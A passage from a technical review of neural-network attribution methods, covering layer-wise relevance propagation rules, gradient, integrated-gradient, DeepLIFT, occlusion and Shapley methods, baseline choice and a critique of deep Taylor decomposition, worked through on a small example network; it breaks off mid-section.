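In their review, Samek and colleagues give another reason why LRP-γ is less noisy. Its backward pass resembles the chain rule for computing a gradient, but with the factors smoothed and biased toward positive values. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an input smooths it similarly, but LRP-γ needs only one backward pass.

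A Taylor derivation alone is weak support for a rule, because almost any way of dividing a single neuron's relevance among its inputs has one. Some root point will reproduce the shares as long as they add up to the neuron's relevance and inputs with zero weight receive nothing. For example, the scores 6 and −3 follow from the root (−1, −2), where 2·(−1) − (−2) = 0. This root is not admissible if the inputs come from a ReLU layer, because they cannot be negative. With an admissible root, the rule compares the neuron's input with a possible one, but other possible inputs would give other scores. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still calls the propagation rules heuristic, while noting that they can be read as a deep Taylor decomposition.

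The Taylor view has been more useful for neurons that multiply two signals. LSTMs, networks for text and other sequences, multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it passes. Three groups proposed different ways to divide the relevance of the product. If the gate is 0.8 and the signal is 0.2, one rule gives all the relevance to the signal, another gives 80% to the gate, and the third gives half to each. Expanding around the nearest root leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero, so the signal receives all the relevance, as in the first rule. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, the first rule was also clearly better than the other two in simulations and on language data with standard LSTMs.

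### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes how this fails in deep image classifiers. LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps because of shattered gradients. The heatmaps from LRP-αβ are clean but look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain.

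Researchers therefore began to use different rules in different layers, a combination called a composite. They usually used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. In the lowest layer they used the zB rule or a flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

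Near the output, signed contributions keep evidence for one class distinct from evidence for another. In the convolutional layers, the effects of individual pixels are hard to separate, so Samek and colleagues recommend rules that assign relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions. The flat rule controls how detailed the heatmap is. For one photograph of a dog and a cat, Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained a heatmap that showed the cat's fur pattern without the flat rule, but only a coarse patch over the cat when they used the rule in every convolutional and pooling layer.

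The word "composite" refers to different combinations of rules in different studies. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) describes LRP-0 for the upper layers and LRP-ε for the middle ones. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones, with and without a flat rule at the bottom.

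### Biases, normalisation and pooling

Biases break conservation in LRP-0 when the denominator includes them. If the contributions to a neuron sum to 4 and its bias is −1, the neuron outputs 3 and passes on 4/3 of its relevance. A positive bias absorbs relevance instead. One option, suggested by Bach and colleagues, is to redistribute the difference among the inputs. Another is to leave biases out of the backward pass, which preserves the total but credits the inputs with the bias's effect.

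Batch normalisation rescales and shifts a neuron's values by amounts that are fixed after training. Practitioners merge it into a neighbouring layer before they run LRP. If a layer multiplies an input by 2 and the normalisation then halves the result, the merged weight is 1. Merging does not change the network's output, and LRP then needs no extra rule for normalisation.

A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in a small group of neurons, and Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the neuron with that value. If two neurons have activations of 5 and 4.9, the first receives all the relevance, but if the second rises to 5.1, it receives all the relevance instead. The deep Taylor rule divides relevance in proportion to the activations, so the same change only lowers the first neuron's share from about 50.5% to 49.5%. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights,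 so the ordinary rules apply.

The first layer needs a different rule because LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume non-negative inputs, and pixel values are often negative after preprocessing. The w² and zB rules do not make this assumption.

Montavon and colleagues also recommend in their tutorial choosing the network to suit the method. They advise using few fully connected layers, replacing max pooling with average or sum pooling, and keeping biases at or below zero during training. This advice helps only people who can train their own network.

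### Selecting rules by their scores

Advice on which rule to use comes mostly from what worked on particular networks. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest first trying the z+ rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameters to set. They find it too unselective for typical image classifiers, but it did better than a composite of rules in earlier measurements on a network that answers questions about images.

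Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether composites improve on uniform rules. Their score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. If the box covers a quarter of the image, a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25. They computed the score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, and for about 15,000 pairs of image and class from the Pascal VOC dataset with CaffeNet. Composites located objects and distinguished between classes better than uniform rules did.

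Like any score based on outlines, this one measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. To check this, they covered either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class's logit more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption that the network relies on the object on average, though not for every image.

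*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) automated the selection of LRP settings by score. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly samples settings and concentrates on the best ones, to tune a separate parameter for each layer of VGG-16. It scored the settings on 64 images for faithfulness, sparseness and stability under small changes to the input. The faithfulness measure compares the relevance of masked pixels with the output after masking. On this measure, tuned LRP-αβ scored 1.46, compared with 0.09 for LRP-0 and 0.07 for integrated gradients. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, averaged 2.24, but its scores varied widely between images.

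These numbers are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. They also did not tune the competing methods or include LRP-αβ with standard settings, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the search and how much from the rule. Tuned LRP-ε scored 0.06, less than LRP-0, even though the two are identical when ε = 0. Either the search excluded values of ε close to zero, or the settings it found did not work as well on new images.

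The heatmaps also depended on what the LRP settings were tuned for. Settings tuned for faithfulness or stability highlighted broad regions, while those tuned for sparseness traced the edges of objects in sharp red and blue. A viewer could take the traced edges as evidence that the network relies on outlines, even though only the LRP settings differed.

A result for LRP applies only to the rules and settings used to produce it. A fair comparison would give every method the same opportunity for tuning, on images that are not in the final test and preferably with a different measure from the one used there. Otherwise, a method with a parameter for each layer has an advantage over one with few or no parameters.

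### Averaging LRP over noisy inputs

LRP is fast enough to run many times on each image. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP heatmaps per second, against 5.8 for a version of integrated gradients that evaluates the network 25 times per heatmap. To reduce artefacts, Montavon and colleagues shift the image a few pixels in various directions, compute a heatmap for each shifted copy, then shift the heatmaps back and average them. SmoothLRP, proposed in 2021, averages the heatmaps of copies of the image with added random noise.

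How many copies such an average needs is the subject of Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, m, so halving it takes four times as many. This rate is the same for LRP and gradients, but m also depends on r, the width of the range in which a score can lie. To keep the error of one score below t, except with probability δ, it is enough that

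m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For gradients, the bound on r grows with the size of the weights in every layer. The bound for LRP-αβ does not depend on the size of the weights, because the rule uses only fractions of a neuron's positive or negative total, and multiplying all the neuron's weights by 10 leaves these fractions unchanged. If the output is scaled to 1, every z+ score lies between 0 and 1, so r = 1. For LRP-γ, a similar bound holds if γ is large enough relative to the imbalance between negative and positive contributions.

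The guarantees are too loose to help in choosing how many copies to average. In practice, people average tens of copies. With r = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 18,400 copies, and even that error is far larger than the average pixel's score in a 224 by 224 image, which is 0.00002. With α = 2 and β = 1, the bound on r grows fourfold with each layer and reaches about 3.2 billion for 16 layers.

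Binder and colleagues therefore also measured convergence directly, by comparing two independent averages for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per average, the median distance between the averages was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for the z+ rule, mostly because the scores were on different scales. After they rescaled the averaged heatmaps to the same overall size, the ratio was 2.2, and for α = 2 and β = 1 it was 1.0. On a small Swin transformer, a different type of image network, LRP-γ converged more slowly than gradients after rescaling. The rescaled results matter more for heatmaps, since software usually rescales the scores before drawing them.

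Fast convergence saves computation, but it doesn't show that a method is faithful, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every input would need no averaging. Randomization tests replace a network's learned parameters with random ones. LRP heatmaps change little in some of these tests, and Binder and colleagues also use the bound to explain this, since it does not depend on the size of the weights.

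## How do gradient, baseline and removal methods assign credit?

Most attribution methods outside the Taylor and LRP families use gradients, compare the input with a baseline, or remove inputs. At the input (2, 1) of the small network, where f = 3, these methods score x1 between 0 and 4 and x2 between −1 and 1.

### Gradient methods

The plain gradient scores each input by its partial derivative, ∂f/∂x_i. At (2, 1), where f = 2·x1 − x2, the scores are 2 and −1. They measure sensitivity and do not add up to the output, which is 3. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues plotted each pixel's largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, which discards the sign.

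Gradient × input gives 4 and −1, which add up to the output, 3, because the small network has no biases. With biases, the sum can be far from the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9 the score is 0. At x = 10.1 the neuron outputs only 0.1, but the score is 10.1 because it leaves out the bias of −10.

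SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the average of f over the surrounding points. This is not true of the version that averages the absolute values of the gradients.

The user has to choose the amount of noise, and the choice can change the sign of a score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second neuron of the small network is active in about 29% of the copies, and the average gradient is (1.41, −0.13). With a standard deviation of 1, the neuron is active in 39%, and the average is (1.04, 0.26).

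Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at a ReLU if the neuron is inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the gradient itself is negative. This removes much of the noise, but as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it also prevents the method from identifying inputs that lower the output.

Guided backpropagation can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). At (3, 1) the network outputs 1, and raising x2 lowers the output. But x2 scores zero because the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is −1, and guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero. This report's small example network has negative weights only below its hidden ReLUs, so there the method returns the ordinary gradient. Sarpong and Commey also cite tests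 in which guided backpropagation's heatmaps looked similar after researchers replaced the network's weights with random values.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of channels, which are small grids of neurons that each respond to one kind of pattern at different positions. If A_k is the grid of activations in channel k, the method computes

w_k = the average of ∂f/∂A_k over all positions

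heatmap = ReLU(Σ w_k·A_k)

Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at some position and weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The heatmap shows this negative value as zero, so the viewer cannot distinguish evidence against the class from no evidence.

The heatmap is also coarse. In VGG-16 the grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Earlier layers have finer grids, but *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that researchers conventionally use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to best balance meaningful patterns and spatial detail. The small network has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

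### Saturation

All gradient methods have difficulty with functions that level off, a problem called saturation. The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is flat beyond x = 1, so both the gradient and gradient × input give x a score of 0 at x = 2. SmoothGrad gives a nonzero score there only if the noise is large enough to move some of the noisy copies of the input below x = 1.

Comparing the input with a baseline solves the problem. With a baseline of 0, x receives a score of 1, the full change in the output. But the score now depends on the baseline. It is 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 again with a baseline of 1.

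How often saturation matters depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues scored the pixels of handwritten digits, then erased those that best distinguished one digit from another, such as an 8 from a 3. Gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, a method designed to avoid saturation. They concluded that saturation was not common in these data.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input i is

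IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α from 0 to 1

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2, then 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

For the small network with baseline (0, 0), the whole line lies in one linear region. The average gradient is (2, −1) and the scores are 4 and −1. With baseline (0, 1), both scores are 0. The score for x2 is zero because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. As x1 rises from 0 to 2, the output falls from 3 to 2, stays flat, then rises back to 3. The slope is −2 for the first quarter of the way, 0 for the next half and 2 for the last quarter, so it averages to zero. The score for x1 is therefore zero because two opposite effects cancel, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell this from an input that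 the network ignores.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), because they account for every change in the output along the line. Two networks that return the same output for every input also receive the same scores, even if their weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it, since training could arrive at either network.

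Completeness and implementation invariance hold for any fixed path between the baseline and the input, not just a straight one. In the small network, changing x1 from 0 to 2 first and then x2 from 0 to 1 gives scores of 4 and −1. Changing x2 first gives 0 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function.

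For images, the straight line fades in fine texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes, and the network's gradient reacts erratically to the noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that adds the image's large-scale structure first. Kim and colleagues tested it with DiffID, which adds pixels to an image and removes them in order of their scores, and compares the effects on the network's confidence. On ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet-18, their path scored 0.342 and the straight line 0.159, where higher is better. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path does not guarantee faithful scores.

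Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores to within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum against the correct total and use more points if it is off.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on both the reference and the input and records how much each neuron changes. It then passes the change in the output backward, using a ratio of finite differences in place of the derivative. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier of an activation function is

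m = (change in its output) / (change in its input)

To get the scores, the method multiplies these ratios and the weights along each route through the network, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the change in the input.

With a reference of (0, 0), the sum inside the first hidden neuron of the small network rises from 0 to 3. The neuron's output rises by the same amount, so the multiplier is 1. The sum inside the second neuron falls from 0 to −1, but its output stays at 0, so the multiplier is 0. The scores for the two inputs are 4 and −1. The rule also handles the neuron ReLU(x − 10) better than gradient × input does. With a reference of 0, the score is 0.1 at x = 10.1 and shrinks smoothly to zero as x falls to 10.

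Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both networks. The Rescale rule assigns the same values in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, because the second network subtracts the 1 at an earlier stage, where it affects only x1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT and LRP among the methods that can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function, and SmoothGrad and SHAP among those that always give the same ones.

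The Rescale rule also does not account for inputs that cancel each other out. In the small network at (2, 1), the second neuron receives 3 from x2 and −4 from x1, so it stays off. The rule gives neither input any credit through this neuron, although the neuron would output 3 if x1 were zero.

The RevealCancel rule was designed for such cases. It treats a neuron's positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In the second neuron, the positive contribution raises the output by 3 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after the negative one, which averages to 1.5. The negative contribution averages −1.5. In the first neuron, the averages are 3.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. Adding up both neurons gives

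x1: 3.5 − 1.5 = 2

x2: −0.5 + 1.5 = 1

Because RevealCancel is sensitive to hidden effects, it can pass scores to a neuron's inputs even when they are only noise and don't activate the neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores in their DNA sequence networks by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and uses the drop in output as its score. In the small network with a baseline of zero, the scores are

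x1: f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 3 − 3 = 0

x2: f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) = 3 − 4 = −1

Setting x1 to zero switches the first neuron off and the second one on, so the output does not change. The scores add up to −1, not 3, because each one measures a separate change.

Occlusion can also miss inputs when either one is enough to produce the output. Shrikumar and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the inputs add up to at least 1. At (1, 1), removing either input alone has no effect, so both score zero, even though removing both reduces the output to 0. The same would happen with an image classifier that could recognise a dog from either its head or its body, if each patch covered only one of them. Larger patches reduce the problem but make the heatmap coarser.

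### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a game among its players. Applied to a network, it starts with all inputs missing, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when input i arrives. The score is the average change over all possible orders. Writing v(S) for the output when only the inputs in set S are present, the formula is

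φ_i = Σ_S |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain i, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

If missing inputs are set to zero, the small network outputs 0 with no inputs, 4 with x1 alone, 3 with x2 alone and 3 with both. If x1 is added first, it contributes 4 and x2 then contributes −1. If x2 is added first, it contributes 3 and x1 then contributes 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. In the example where occlusion failed, each input gets one half.

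Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four of these conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players receive equal scores, a player who never changes the result receives zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The proof takes v as given, so it does not determine how to represent a missing input.

How a method fills in missing inputs can change the scores, even with the same data. Suppose the training data consist of equal numbers of the points (0, 0) and (2, 1), for which the average output is 1.5. A method that fills in a missing input from a random training example, regardless of the inputs that are present, gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.5. A method that uses only training examples matching the inputs that are present gives both a score of 0.75, because either x1 = 2 or x2 = 1 is enough to identify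 the point.

The first option, called interventional, evaluates the network at (2, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The second, called conditional, avoids such points but can credit an input that the network ignores if that input is correlated with one the network uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement about which is better and ask researchers to name the version they use.

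### SHAP approximations

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, in 2017. KernelSHAP fits a formula of the form φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_d·z_d to the network's outputs, where z_i is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit must be exact when all inputs are missing and when all are present, so for the small network φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 3. The outputs for x1 alone and x2 alone are 4 and 3, and the closest fit to both is φ_1 = 2 and φ_2 = 1, which are the Shapley values.

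With more inputs, the fit gives more weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For ten inputs, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. Using every set gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice the software uses a random sample, which introduces error.

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. For the small network, the Rescale rule gives 4 and −1, while the Shapley values are 2 and 1. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's claim that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. GradientSHAP picks random baselines and random points on the lines between them and the input, then averages the gradient at those points multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, it also gives 4 and −1. Two methods that report "SHAP values" can therefore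 disagree on the same prediction and baseline, even without sampling error.

### What the methods cost

The table compares the methods by their scores at (2, 1) and by the number of passes through the network per heatmap. Here d is the number of inputs, n the number of noisy copies and m the number of points on the line. The baseline is (0, 0) unless the table gives another.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Forward passes | Backward passes |
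|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.13 | n | n |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −1 | m | m |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | m | m |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 | d + 1 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 2^d | 0 |

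Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer. DeepLIFT can reuse the reference's forward pass for further inputs. Kim and colleagues measured about one second per image for integrated gradients with 200 points on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre chip.

Removal methods need no access to the network's weights or gradients, but they take more forward passes as the number of inputs grows. Occluding a 224 by 224 image one pixel at a time takes 50,177 passes, while occluding it in patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes 197. Computing exact Shapley values takes more than a million passes for 20 inputs. Sampling random orders of the inputs takes fewer, but a single order for a 100 by 100 image still takes about 10,000. People therefore usually group pixels into larger regions, and the scores then also depend on the grouping.

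### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero. The first condition is needed because an adversarial example can also give an output near zero while looking like an ordinary photograph. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for molecules, uses an all-zero input and justifies it by checking that all 14 of its test networks predict no pattern for that input.

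Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the condition that the baseline's output must be zero. Their example is an object detector, which outputs the coordinates of a box around each object. It still outputs a box when the image is black, and there is no obvious way to find an image that makes the coordinates zero. They let the user choose any baseline, but the scores then explain only the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Requiring an output of zero would not determine a single baseline either. The small network outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (−1, −1), but integrated gradients gives its two inputs scores of 4 and −1 with the first baseline and 4.5 and −1.5 with the second.

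Another drawback of a black baseline for images is that integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, because it multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Black fur would score zero even if the network used it to recognise a cat. Kim and colleagues also use a black baseline, and they acknowledge that a fixed baseline may limit the quality of the scores for inputs where the right baseline is unclear.

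Deletion tests don't settle which baseline to use, because they also have to replace pixels with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that even for a linear model, the replacement used in a deletion test determines which attribution methods score best. They also tested common replacements, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels, on deep image classifiers. None of them both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted a class when the entire image consisted of the replacement.

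*FRInGe* (2026) describes how researchers moved from using a single baseline to averaging over many. Expected gradients, for example, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, weight baselines differently for each image. They used six baselines, including black, white and random noise. A baseline gets more weight if masking only a few of the pixels that score highest with it reduces the network's output. On seven networks, this improved deletion scores by 19% to 36% over equal weights. Part of the gain comes from setting the weights with a test much like the one that measures the result.

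In specialised applications, the best baseline often depends on the question being asked. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a network classifies a microscope slide as containing a tumour by comparing it with patches from slides without one. The average slide was a worse baseline because it favoured the more common class. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests using the usual conditions for that day of the year or a reference forecast, and warns that the overall average may be a state that never occurs. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of personal or financial data rarely have a neutral baseline, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with every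 attribution because heatmaps from different baselines may be uncorrelated.

Text has no equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline. Language models convert each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the average embedding, the embedding of the masking token, and the embedding of the padding token. Sundararajan and colleagues favoured zeros because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training.

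*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model that learned to fill in masked words, because that token stands for missing information. Models that generate text one token at a time have no such token, and the paper argues that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. Results for these models conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from zero performs poorly on large language models and concentrates the scores on the first few tokens. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested, both on language models and on models that also process images.

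## Does Taylor's theorem justify the deep decomposition?

Researchers often cite deep Taylor decomposition as the theoretical basis of LRP. In a 2022 overview, Holzinger and colleagues counted this basis among LRP's main advantages and said it made LRP trustworthy. Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory and derived four results about applying Taylor's theorem layer by layer. They concluded that deep Taylor decomposition either reduces to a form of gradient × input or can justify virtually any heatmap. Sixt (2024) repeated this conclusion in a doctoral dissertation.

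### Where a valid root can lie

A first-order Taylor expansion requires the function's partial derivatives to be continuous on an area that contains both the input and the root. A ReLU network meets this condition only within a linear region, because its gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions. The expansion is exact when the root is in the same linear region as the input, but the theorem gives no bound on the error when the root is outside it.

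Expanding one layer at a time does not avoid this restriction, according to Sixt and Landgraf's first result. The area of valid roots for a layer is never larger than the linear region of the part of the network from that layer up to the output. The proof works down from the output. At the last layer, the relevance is the output itself, so the two areas are the same. Each step down adds a layer to the function being expanded, which can add boundaries between linear regions but, they argue, cannot enlarge the area of valid roots.

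This result holds for the relevances in a layer taken together, but deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately, and a single neuron's relevance can be linear over a larger area. In the small network, the relevance of the first hidden neuron is ReLU(2·x1 − x2), whose only crease is at x2 = 2·x1. The network's output has another crease at 3·x2 = 2·x1, where the second neuron switches on. For a network with one hidden layer, Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any root on the active side of the neuron's own crease.

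The expansion of the first neuron is therefore exact under every rule in the table below, but its root is usually not a root of the network. The input is (2, 1), where f = 3.

| Rule | Root of the first neuron | h2 at the root | f at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| z+ rule | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| w² rule | (0.8, 1.6) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
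| zB rule, inputs from 0 to 3 | (1, 2) | 4 | 4 |

Moving from the input to the w² root switches the first neuron off but switches the second one on, and the output rises from 3 to 3.2. The w² scores of 2.4 and 0.6 correctly account for the first neuron's fall from 3 to 0, but they do not explain why the network outputs 3 instead of 0, which is what a reader would normally take a heatmap that adds up to 3 to explain.

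In deeper networks, even the expansion of a single neuron can fail. The training-free relevance model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant c. Suppose the output neuron computes ReLU(h1 − h2) instead of h1 + h2. At (2, 1) it still outputs 3, and the z+ rule assigns all of this to h1, so c = 1. The rule then lowers x1 until h1 reaches zero, at (0.5, 1). But h2 becomes active as x1 falls and reduces the relevance of h1, so c drops to 2/3 at x1 = 1.25 and to zero at x1 = 1.

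The relevance of h1 therefore reaches zero at (1, 1), well before the root that the rule assumes. The slope with respect to x1 is 4 on the active side of this point, so an expansion around it gives x1 a score of 4 and leaves a remainder of −1. The z+ rule gives x1 a score of 3, which matches the output, but only because it ignores the change in c. Sixt and Landgraf point out that c can be constant only while the root stays in the input's linear region, and that the rules do not guarantee this.

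They also dispute the reason for keeping biases at or below zero, which was to make the origin a root. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 at x = 0, but its gradient is 0 there and 1 at x = 3, so the origin is in the wrong linear region for explaining the output at x = 3. The boundary at x = 1 still works as a root if one uses the gradient on its active side, as Montavon and colleagues do.

### Fixed and moving roots

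The next two results depend on whether the root changes when the layer's input changes slightly. Each share of relevance is a slope times the difference between an input and its value at the root, and the next expansion requires the derivative of this share.

If the root is fixed, the derivative of the difference is 1 and only the slope remains. Repeating this from layer to layer multiplies the slopes together, as in the chain rule, and the product is the network's ordinary gradient. Every pixel's relevance then has the form

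R_p(x) = R_p(x̃) + ∂f/∂x_p · (x_p − x̃_p)

If the root is the origin and the relevance there is zero, the decomposition is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf argue that a fixed root for each linear region is a natural choice because the search is needed only once per region. But the gradient jumps from one region to the next, and deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be more stable than the gradient.

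If the root moves with the input, the derivative of the difference is 1 minus the root's own rate of change. The theory does not determine this rate, although it affects the scores. Consider the small network at (2, 1.5), where h1 = 2.5, h2 = 0.5 and gradient × input gives scores of 0 and 3. Suppose we expand the output around h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.4, so that the hidden neurons receive relevances of 2.5 and 0.1. We then expand both neurons around the origin. The scores depend on where the value 0.4 came from:

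- If 0.4 is a fixed number, the second neuron's relevance is h2 − 0.4. This has the same slopes as h2, and the scores of x1 and x2 are again 0 and 3.
- If 0.4 is 80% of h2, the second neuron's relevance is 0.2·h2. Its slopes are a fifth as large, and the scores are 3.2 and −0.6.

The root has the same numerical value in both cases, and the creases do not cause the difference. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that moving roots can justify any explanation. They infer this from their formula, without constructing roots for every possible heatmap. The conclusion also has limits, since an input whose weights are all zero can never receive a score.

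Montavon and colleagues would exclude this example because they require a neuron's relevance to be zero at the root. But this requirement doesn't determine the direction in which to search for the root. The roots of LRP-0 and the z+ rule both meet it, yet the two rules give different scores at this input. The LRP-0 root is fixed at the origin, which is why the rule reproduces gradient × input, while the roots of the w², z+ and zB rules move with the input.

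### Smooth activation functions

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the creases. One such function is softplus, ln(1 + e^z), which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. The root could then lie anywhere, though an accurate expansion around a distant root might require many higher-order terms.

Higher-order derivatives are another obstacle, which Sixt and Landgraf describe in their fourth result. The share that a neuron passes down contains a slope evaluated at the root. In a ReLU network this slope is constant within a linear region, so its derivative is zero. In a softplus network the slope changes as the root moves, so expanding the share in the layer below brings in a second derivative. The next layer brings in a third, and a network with 16 layers would involve derivatives up to order 16. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. A fixed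 root avoids them because the slope there is constant, but the scores then have the gradient form again, with the slopes taken at the roots.

### Testing the roots on a random network

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the rules' roots fall in practice. They built a network with ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, using random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, computed the roots under four rules, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

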